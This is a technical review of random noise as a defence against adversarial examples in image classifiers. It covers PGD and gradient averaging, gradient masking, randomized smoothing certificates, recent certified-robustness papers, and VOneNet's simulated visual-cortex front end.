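# Noise in the early layers of neural networks as a defence against adversarial examples

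## Adversarial examples, noisy neurons and the difficulty of testing a random model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels, scores each possible label and chooses the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. One family of defences adds random noise to the network, often at the pixels or in the first layers. This approach is partly inspired by biology, since neurons in the visual cortex also respond noisily. For example, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced VOneNet, which puts a fixed, noisy simulation of the primate primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary network. Several noisy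 networks achieve good accuracy under attack, but noise can make an attack fail without removing the network's weaknesses, so good accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network is robust.

### The perturbation budget

There must be a limit on how much an attacker can change an image, because otherwise they could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, another image z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier scores a class other than c highest at z, the distance between x and z is at most ε (the perturbation budget), and z is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

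The changes a budget allows depend on the norm used to measure their size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A toy example shows how changes this small can matter. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total is positive. For one image the total is +0.5. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only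 0.0003, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, so the classifier no longer answers "cat". The perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, the effects would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.02.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

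Real networks are not simple sums, so the attacker has to search for the harmful direction. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack models and to train them. It relies on the model's loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and on the gradient of that loss, which gives for each pixel value how fast the loss rises when the value increases. One step of the ℓ∞ version is

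xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) ),

where f is the model, y the correct label and α the step size. The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and keeps only the sign of each entry. Every value then moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original or has left the valid range. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that starts at the original and always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps, while the others go on adjusting. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the crude version: a single step of size ε.

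For several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their models were deterministic, so the attacker always got the same gradient at a given point.

Testers usually report white-box accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker knows the whole model. This accuracy is an upper bound on the true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

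Adversarial training uses the attack as a teacher. At each step of training, PGD perturbs the images against the current model, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Formally, it looks for the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss any allowed perturbation δ can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

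Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 46 per cent accurate under attack. When Croce and Hein later attacked it with stronger methods, its accuracy fell only to 44 per cent, while the same methods lowered the accuracy of some other published defences by 20 or 30 percentage points. Adversarial training is the usual baseline because it held up under these stronger attacks.

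### Noise in neurons

When the same image is shown repeatedly, a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, produces a different number of spikes, or electrical pulses, each time. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* (Carandini, 2004) reports that the variance of the response across trials is roughly proportional to its mean, and close to that of a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently and the variance of the count equals the mean. Under a Poisson process, a neuron that averages 4 spikes has a standard deviation of 2, and one that averages 25 has a standard deviation of 5, so the noise grows with the response but shrinks as a proportion of it.

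To find the source of the variability, Carandini also recorded the voltage inside cells together with their spikes. In one cell, the variance of the voltage grew less than fourfold across the whole range of responses, while the variance of the firing rate grew almost a hundredfold. The firing threshold accounts for most of the difference. Many stimuli bring the voltage only just up to the threshold, so a small fluctuation can determine whether a trial has hardly any spikes or plenty. A simple model with constant noise followed by a threshold reproduced the growth of variance with the mean. Carandini could not say what use this amplification might be to the animal.

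The Poisson rule is an approximation that fits some cortical areas better than others. *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* (Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel, 2025) used recordings from monkeys to separate the irregularity of spike timing from changes in the underlying firing rate. A Poisson neuron scores 1 on the paper's irregularity index. The average was 1.22 in V4, a later visual area, but 0.68 in a parietal area and 0.51 in premotor cortex. The rule seems reasonable enough for a model of early vision, though it would be a poor description of the cortex as a whole.

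Units in an artificial network output a number rather than a train of spikes. To imitate neuronal noise, a designer treats that number as a mean response and adds a random amount whose variance grows with the mean.

### Where the noise enters, and when

Noise can enter a network in several places:

- **At the pixels.** The network receives a slightly different image each time.
- **In the activity of the first layer.** VOneNet works this way. So does a speech-recognition network that Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) built for *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, with noise after a simulated inner ear.
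- **In later layers.** Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units.
- **In the weights.** The model draws new weights for each prediction, as Bayesian neural networks do.

Some defences, such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), randomise only the final scores. This leaves the network's features unchanged, so it can do little to protect the network except mislead the attacker. Noise in the early layers changes the features themselves, so it can also act in other ways.

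When the noise is added matters as much as where, and a designer can add it during training, during inference, or both. With training noise, the later layers receive a different noisy version of each image every time and have to learn weights that work regardless. Inference noise makes the finished model itself random, so it may give different answers to the same image. In practice, designers who use strong inference noise usually train with noise too, because a model trained without it loses accuracy on ordinary images once the noise is added.

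### Why one noisy gradient can mislead

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, weights and noise distribution, but not the particular noise the model will sample when it classifies an input. If the noise stays on at inference, the attacker therefore computes a perturbation using one sample of the noise, and the model classifies the perturbed input using another.

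Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out the consequences. Call the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival the margin. For a classifier with linear scores and two classes, a perturbation δ fails exactly when

margin / (‖g‖ · cos φ) > ‖δ‖,

or when φ is 90° or more. Here g is the gradient of the margin for the draw used at inference, and φ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that shrinks the margin fastest. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aimed perturbation succeeds once its length exceeds 0.5. If the aim is off by 60°, it has to be twice as long. At 90° no length is enough.

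Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so noise can easily produce large angles between gradients. If each noisy gradient is the mean gradient plus a random part three times as long, a single sample points about 72° away from the mean gradient. Averaging shrinks the random part by the square root of the number of samples, which reduces the angle to about 34° with 20 samples and about 17° with 100.

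This is the idea behind gradient averaging, which the literature calls expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker replaces the single gradient in the PGD step with the mean over m fresh noise draws θ₁, …, θₘ:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ, θⱼ), y) ) ).

Averaging the gradient over m noise samples takes m gradient computations per step instead of one. In Däubener and Fischer's experiments, accuracy under attack fell as the number of samples rose, whether the randomness came from input noise, weight noise or dropout. Noisier gradients need more samples, so no fixed m is right for every model, and a careful tester raises m until the accuracy stops falling. Current work still tests random models by averaging. Attackers who see only a model's scores can average those instead, and in *Random Logit Scaling*, a wider range of random factors forces the attacker to average over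 more queries.

Däubener and Fischer also argue that averaging can never completely cancel the effect of randomness, because the draw at inference is still random however well the attacker knows the mean. In the example above, even a perfect estimate of the mean gradient would lie 72° from the gradient of a single fresh draw. Their own algebra weakens this argument, because the noisy gradient at inference is also longer than the mean gradient. In the linear case, the extra length offsets the angle on average, so the perturbation lowers the margin by as much as it would in a noise-free average of the model. In their experiments, averaging 100 draws per prediction instead of using one, which removes most of the model's randomness, raised accuracy under attack only from 35.8 to 36.5 per cent for a Bayesian network and from 42.6 to 42.8 per cent for a dropout network. Robustness that remains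 after thorough averaging probably comes mostly from the average model, with little contribution from the randomness of individual draws.

An attack on a random model does not always need to average gradients over several samples at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction. Ten PGD steps with five samples each succeeded on every image, and so did fifty steps with one sample each. Successive steps start from nearly the same point, so their errors partly average out.

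### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Gradient masking makes a model look robust because the attack gets useless gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist. Besides randomness, Athalye and colleagues list two other causes: operations with no usable derivative, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They traced the robustness of seven out of nine defences from a single 2018 conference to gradient masking. Overconfidence can also cause it. Croce and Hein tested a deterministic CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so extreme that almost every entry of the gradient came out as zero. Its accuracy was 80 per cent under a gradient attack on the usual loss, but fell to 40 per cent under a varied set of attacks.

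Athalye and colleagues describe five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.
- Attacks that ignore the gradient beat attacks that use it.
- An unlimited budget does not bring the attacker complete success.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), who focus on noise-injecting defences, object that the list misses some cases of masking.

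Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to make such judgements. It combines two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, a third gradient method that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The "rand" version, for random models, uses only the two PGD variants and averages 20 gradients at each step.

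That version has a mixed record. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reported that, against defences that transform the image at random, it did worse than the standard version, which did worse than simple PGD with averaging. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that it also did worse than averaged PGD against another kind of random defence. The paper attributed this to flaws in the published code and proposed a repair that repeats the evaluation 20 times and keeps the most damaging example. A high "rand" score for a noisy network therefore needs to be checked using PGD with plenty of samples.

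### Three ways noise could help

Noise may only give the attacker bad gradient directions, leaving the network about as fragile as before. If so, the advantage should vanish once the attacker averages enough gradients.

Noise may instead hide the perturbation at inference. Suppose an attack raises a unit's mean response from 4 to 4.5 while the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The shift is then hard to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation in later layers, and better gradients do not remove this protection. But if the attack shifts 100 such units and their noise is independent, the summed response moves by 50 against a standard deviation of about 20, which is easier to detect. Hiding should therefore work against small perturbations and fail as the attack is allowed larger ones. It should also disappear when the noise is switched off.

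The remaining possibility is that training noise helps the back end, the trained layers after the noisy stage, learn better features. That benefit should persist when the model runs without noise. Dapello and colleagues found that training their speech network with noise made it more robust even when they tested it without noise. Leaving the noise on during the test raised its accuracy further. They averaged eight gradients per step in the attack, but the extra gain could still come from the noise hiding the perturbations or from the attack needing more samples, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

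## What protection noise can guarantee mathematically

Showing that a noisy network is robust requires a proof, because attacks can only reveal weaknesses. With Gaussian noise, it is possible to prove a limit on how much any perturbation of a given size can change the network's answers, whatever attack produces it. This limit is strict for very small perturbations, but it guarantees almost nothing at the commonly used size of 8/255.

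### The bound for a noisy front end

Take a network whose front end multiplies the image x by a fixed matrix W and then adds independent Gaussian noise n, with standard deviation σ, to every resulting feature. The back end can be any network at all. It receives Wx + n for the clean image and Wx + Wδ + n once the attacker has added a perturbation δ. The attacker knows everything except the noise draw. The perturbation can then change the probability of any answer by at most

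2Φ(‖Wδ‖ / 2σ) − 1,

where ‖Wδ‖ is the straight-line length of the shift in the features, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The proof starts with the noisy features. Over many draws, the clean image produces a Gaussian cloud of feature vectors, and the attacked image produces a cloud of the same shape with its centre ‖Wδ‖ away. The best way to guess which cloud a single vector came from is to pick the nearer centre. Only the position along the line between the centres matters, and the halfway point lies ‖Wδ‖/2σ standard deviations from each of them. A clean vector therefore falls on the clean side with probability Φ(‖Wδ‖/2σ), and an attacked vector falls there with probability 1 − Φ(‖Wδ‖/2σ). The difference is 2Φ(‖Wδ‖/2σ) − 1, and no other yes-or-no test on the features can produce a larger one. This maximum difference is called the total variation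 distance. It is 0 when the clouds coincide and approaches 1 as they separate.

The back end cannot make the clean and attacked cases easier to tell apart. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives a short argument. If the distance between the two clouds is t, we can draw pairs of vectors, one from each cloud, that are identical except in a fraction t of cases. The back end gives identical vectors the same answer, so the probability of any answer differs by at most t between the clean and attacked cases. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that later processing cannot add information.

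Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, combined the two steps for noise on the pixels and derived their effect on accuracy. If a model answers from a single noisy pass, any attack of the given size lowers its accuracy by at most the bound. For example, if the model is right 80 per cent of the time on clean images and the bound is 0.09, no such attack can bring its accuracy below 71 per cent. The proof does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain this part of a network's robustness.

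The formula also covers noise that is stronger in some directions than others. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the ratio ‖Wδ‖/σ becomes √((Wδ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Wδ)), which measures the shift in each direction relative to the noise in that direction. Noise gives no protection against a shift in a direction where the noise has no variance.

Neuronal noise is harder to analyse because its variance follows the mean, so an attack that changes a unit's response also changes the noise. For a single unit, Devroye and colleagues bound the distance by the sum of two terms, one for the change in the mean and one for the change in the variance. If an attack raises a unit's mean from 4 to 4.5 and the variance equals the mean, the first term is 0.125 and the second is 0.19. The change in the noise can therefore make the clean and attacked responses easier for the back end to tell apart. The worst case is a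 silent unit, whose mean response is exactly zero. It has no noise, so any perturbation that activates it is fully detectable.

### Numbers for noise on the pixels

If the noise is added directly to the pixels, W leaves the image unchanged and ‖Wδ‖ is the length of the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who moves every value by ε produces a perturbation of length ε × √3,072, or about 55.4 ε. The table gives the resulting bounds for noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, which makes an image very grainy, and for noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole range.

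| Budget per value | Length of the perturbation | Bound at σ = 0.25 | Bound at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.9995 | 0.61 |

At 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness step, noise with σ = 0.25 lets the attacker change the answers very little. At 8/255 the perturbation is seven times as long as σ, and the bound allows almost any change in the answers. A noisy network may still do much better than the bound at 8/255, because the bound covers the worst possible back end, not just trained ones. But if it does well there, the overlap of the clouds cannot be the reason. Either the back end has learned features that the attack cannot easily exploit, or the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

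The same change per value is more dangerous in a larger image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet photographs, has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of 1/1020 per value has length 0.38, and the bound at σ = 0.25 rises from 0.09 to 0.55. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that larger images also tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages blocks of 16 pixels, which divides the noise by four, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise. This helps against an attacker limited to a fixed ℓ2 length. If the attacker can instead change each pixel by a fixed amount, the extra noise only offsets the length of the perturbation, which also grows fourfold.

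### Why the filters matter

Because the bound depends on ‖Wδ‖, scaling down the filters can make it as small as desired, but this also makes the classes harder to tell apart under the noise. For example, suppose there are two classes with one image each, the images are a distance of 4 apart, and σ = 1. If W leaves the images unchanged, the best possible back end recognises a noisy image 97.7 per cent of the time, and a perturbation of length 1 can change that probability by at most 0.38. Multiplying every filter by a quarter lowers the bound to 0.10, but the two images are then only 1 apart in the features, and the best possible accuracy falls to 69 per cent.

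Protection depends on the filters' gain on the class signal relative to their gain on the perturbation. If W keeps full gain along the line between the two images and a quarter of that gain in every other direction, accuracy stays at 97.7 per cent, and the bound for a perturbation at right angles to the line is 0.10. For a perturbation along the line, the bound is 0.38 again, because any linear front end scales the signal and the perturbation by the same factor. Fixed filters can therefore weaken perturbations that look nothing like a change of class, such as fine patterns of pixels, but they give no relative advantage against a step straight towards the other class.

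When W is invertible, adding n to the features has the same effect as adding W⁻¹n to the image. Adding plain noise after a filter bank is therefore equivalent to adding patterned noise to the pixels, which is strong in directions that the filters suppress and weak in directions that they amplify.

### Randomized smoothing

The bound so far concerns the answer from a single noisy pass. Randomized smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer, which can stay the same even when the individual probabilities move a good deal. In the version that Cohen and colleagues analysed, a base classifier receives the image plus Gaussian noise on every pixel. If it gives the top class with probability p > ½, then the vote cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

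R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof considers all base classifiers that give the top class with probability p at x, and finds the one that would lose the most votes when the image moves by δ. This classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, it still gives the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. R is also the largest radius that can be certified from p alone, because for any longer perturbation the vote would change for some base classifier with the same p.

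The general bound from the start of this section gives a smaller radius than Cohen and colleagues' bound, which uses the worst case for the particular value of p. Pinot and colleagues show that the most likely class stays the most likely if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least twice the total variation distance. If p = 0.9 and a single other class has the remaining 0.1, this guarantees a radius of only 0.52 at σ = 0.5.

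Noise adds no protection to a linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and that R is then the distance from the image to the decision boundary. For the toy cat classifier of the previous section, that distance is 0.90. The classifier labels 96 per cent of noisy copies "cat" at σ = 0.5 and 82 per cent at σ = 1, but R is 0.90 both times. Any benefit from the vote must therefore come from the curves in a real network's decision boundary, or from what the network learned by training on noisy images.

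Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p that is wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time. If that limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, because p could still be slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies agree. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

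Results are usually reported as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. Ordinary accuracy fell as the noise increased, from 67 per cent for the model used at radius 0.5 to 44 per cent for the one used at 3.0.

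### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that the vote stays the same, not that it is correct. It also doesn't cover individual passes, so a noisy network that answers after one pass may have p = 0.9 on some image and still be wrong on one draw in ten without any attack. A small certified radius does not show that adversarial examples exist just outside it, because the proof assumes a worst case that the real network rarely matches.

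The guarantee is in the ℓ2 norm, and it becomes weak when converted to a limit per pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of only about 3/255 to every value. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, and at σ = 0.5 the base classifier would have to give the same answer on 99.97 per cent of noisy copies. On a 224 × 224 image the radius would have to be 12.2. That would require σ above 3 even if the classifier gave the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, and noise that strong would hide the picture.

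An attacker can also try to make the procedure abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can do this by leaving the vote nearly tied. Certified accuracy is also an average, so it can hide classes on which the model is less accurate. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work in which smoothing shrank the decision regions and made accuracy uneven across classes.

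### Noise after a layer of limited sensitivity

Smoothing with noise on the pixels adds the noise before the network computes any learned features. The first certified defence of this family was more flexible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) added noise after a network's first layer and used the layer's sensitivity Δ to translate the guarantee back to the pixels. Δ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two images. For a linear layer and ℓ2 lengths, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. A perturbation of length L then shifts the features by at most ΔL, so the noise has to be large compared with ΔL.

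They took their proof from differential privacy, a theory that protects the records in a database by adding noise to the results of calculations on it. Here the pixels play the part of the records. The noise has to ensure that, for any set S of outputs and any perturbation up to length L,

P(clean output in S) ≤ e^κ · P(attacked output in S) + τ,

and Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/τ)) · ΔL/κ is enough for κ up to 1. The main experiments used κ = 1 and τ = 0.05. With Δ = 1 and L = 0.1, the standard deviation comes to 0.25, and in a two-class problem the certificate requires an average score above 0.90 for the top class. Cohen and colleagues' theorem, applied to the noisy features, has a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p)/Δ in the pixels, and for the same noise and the same perturbation it needs a p of only 0.65. The older certificates were loose for this reason.

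The design has three conditions that apply to any noisy front end. No connection may bypass the noise, because the back end would then receive the clean features. The noise should come early, because the sensitivity of several consecutive layers can usually be bounded only by multiplying their separate bounds, which soon gives a large overestimate. Training must not be free to rescale the layer before the noise, because if it multiplied the filters by 100, the noise would become negligible and the guarantee would disappear. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the filters after each training step so that Δ stayed at or below 1. A front end with frozen filters, like the one in VOneNet, avoids the problem because training cannot rescale them.

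Their ImageNet model built for L = 0.1 had an accuracy of 68.3 per cent on unperturbed images, down from 77.5 per cent without noise, and a certified accuracy of 59 per cent for ℓ2 perturbations of length below 0.09. They also attacked their CIFAR-10 model, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Against ℓ2 attacks, it matched Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model for perturbations up to a length of about 1.2, far larger than those it could certify. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it did worse than that model, with its accuracy falling to zero at a budget of 0.06, where the adversarially trained model still had 22 per cent.

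### Training noise as a smoothness penalty

These certificates are valid however the network was trained, but they guarantee little unless it was trained with noise. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy was close to zero. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) explains how such training affects a network.

Suppose the network has one output y(x), the target is t, and the loss is ½(y − t)². Training adds noise with mean zero and a small variance η² to each input. Expanding y around x and averaging over the noise gives roughly

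½(y − t)² + ½η² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + a term containing (y − t) times second derivatives of y.

At the best solution, y equals the average target for each input, and the last term averages out to zero. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the network's squared slopes, so training with noise favours functions that change slowly as the input changes. The result assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average targets.

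If the noise is added after a front end, it penalises the slopes of the back end with respect to the features. Neuronal noise weights each squared slope by the variance of that unit's noise, so it most strongly discourages steep dependence on the most active units. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) extends the analysis to noise added at every layer and finds that the noise penalises functions with high-frequency variation and leads to larger classification margins.

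This smoothing survives when the noise is off at inference, but there are two reasons to expect it to protect less than adversarial training.

The penalty applies to random directions, but an attacker picks the worst one. Random noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 to disturb the toy cat classifier's total as much as an attack of 8/255 does. That is well over the full range from black to white.

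The penalty also fades as the network becomes confident. For the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, Bishop divides each squared slope by y(1 − y), where y is the probability the network gives to a class. The slope of y is y(1 − y) times the slope of the raw score behind it, so the penalty weights the squared slope of the raw score by y(1 − y). This weight is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99. Once a network fits an image well, small noise therefore does little more to flatten the scores around that image.

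### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Strong noise certifies large radii but lowers accuracy at small ones, and recent work has mostly tried to avoid this trade-off in choosing σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image. Without a safeguard, this would invalidate the proof, because an attacker could change the noise level by changing the image. The method therefore uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6, 20.0 and 15.7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. Inference took about 60 per cent more computation than standard smoothing.

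*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 84.3 per cent at radius 0.5 and 76.1 per cent at radius 3.0, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for the best earlier method in its comparison. It avoids most of the sampling by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network around each image. The new figures are therefore only as trustworthy as this approximation, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no assumption about the network. They are also not comparable with ℓ2 results, since a perturbation with an ℓ1 length of 3 is usually much shorter in ℓ2.

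Robustness can also be certified without noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the gap between the top two scores gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. They scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 per cent at radius 1 over earlier networks of the same kind. The guarantee is deterministic, and computing it takes one pass through the network.

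Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine limited stretching with noise inside the network. Their HyCAS design replaces each convolution layer with three parallel streams of filters that cannot stretch differences. The filters in one stream are drawn at random. HyCAS then multiplies the features by a random mask of values between 0 and 1 and adds the result back to the features. The mask does not depend on the image, so this step can at most double a difference. Δ now stands for the gap between the top two scores averaged over the masks. If the whole network at most doubles differences, no perturbation shorter than Δ/4 can change the answer.

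With Gaussian noise at the input as well, HyCAS has the highest certified accuracy in the paper's comparison:

| ℓ2 radius | HyCAS, CIFAR-10 | HyCAS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| 1.0 | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| 1.5 | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| 2.0 | 12.5% | 24.8% |

These figures are uncertain, because the argument that one block at most doubles a difference does not carry over to a stack of blocks. Two blocks could quadruple it and ten could multiply it by 1,024, in which case the safe radius would be Δ/2,048. Dhar and colleagues write that a block can double the network's overall constant, yet they put the constant of the full stack at 2. This problem would not affect ordinary smoothing, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows a random base classifier, but ordinary smoothing cannot account for all of the results. On CIFAR-10, HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 8.5 per cent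 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. The sampling procedure would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each image to certify that radius, which is eight times σ.

The comparison with plain smoothing on ImageNet also looks wrong. At σ = 0.25, the paper lists plain smoothing at 48.7 per cent for radius 0.25 and at zero for radius 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues reported 49 per cent at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the paper lists 36.8 per cent at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues reported 37 per cent at radius 1.0. The paper seems to list the baseline results at half their true radius. Against the original numbers, HyCAS's lead shrinks to about 7 percentage points at radius 0.5 and 4 at radius 1.0.

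Even at face value, these certificates cover only a minority of CIFAR-10 images at the usual ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation within that budget can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which lies between the last two rows of the table, so HyCAS would certify between 12.5 and 23.4 per cent of images against it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which has no certificate, kept 44 per cent accuracy under the strongest attacks that Croce and Hein tried. HyCAS does far better in Dhar and colleagues' own ℓ∞ tests, with 86.9 per cent accuracy on chest X-rays under AutoAttack at 8/255, but that figure comes from an attack on a random model, and no certificate supports it.

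## Removing the parts of a simulated visual cortex one by one

Some noisy networks resist perturbations larger than the mathematical guarantees cover, and the guarantees do not explain why. VOneNet's front end consists of separate parts, so Dapello and colleagues could study this question by experiment. They removed or altered the parts one at a time, retrained the network, and measured how much accuracy it lost under attack.

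### V1 match and accuracy under attack

Dapello and colleagues began with 30 existing networks trained on ImageNet, to find out whether those that respond to images more like V1 are also harder to fool. They used recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys that had viewed 450 images of textures and noise patterns. For each network, they chose the layer that best matched V1 and used linear regression to predict each neuron's responses from that layer. The network's V1 score is the share of the variance in the neurons' responses that these predictions explain on images left out of the fit.

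Across 30 networks, the V1 score correlated strongly with accuracy under weak white-box attacks (r = 0.85) and accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in accuracy. Three of the networks had undergone adversarial training and scored highly on both measures. Without them, r was 0.73, and the V1 score accounted for 53 per cent of the variance. With attack budgets four times as large, r for all 30 networks was still 0.82.

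A correlation among existing networks cannot show that V1-like features cause robustness, because the networks also differ in many other ways. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a later and broader comparison, also found a much weaker link. When it attacked networks with AutoAttack, their match to neural data explained at most 13 per cent of the variance in robustness. But it averaged the match over all its neural benchmarks, so the link could still be stronger for V1 alone.

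### How the VOneBlock works

Dapello and colleagues replaced the first block of an ordinary network with a model of V1 called the VOneBlock, which has a layer of fixed filters, a layer of simulated cells and a layer of noise. A small trained layer compresses the block's output to the input size of the rest of the network, which is trained in the usual way.

The filters are Gabor filters, striped patches that fade out from the centre. With u measured across the stripes and v along them, each filter has the form

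G(u, v) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp( −½(u²/σ₁² + v²/σ₂²) ) · cos(2πfu + φ),

where f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field, φ sets the position of the stripes, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size and shape of the patch. The model treats a 224-pixel image as 8 degrees wide. A filter tuned to 2 cycles per degree therefore repeats every 14 pixels, and the finest filters, at 5.6 cycles per degree, repeat every 5 pixels. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from the distributions that earlier studies had measured in monkeys. The standard VOneBlock has 512 channels, each of which looks at one colour and covers the image in a grid of 56 × 56 positions.

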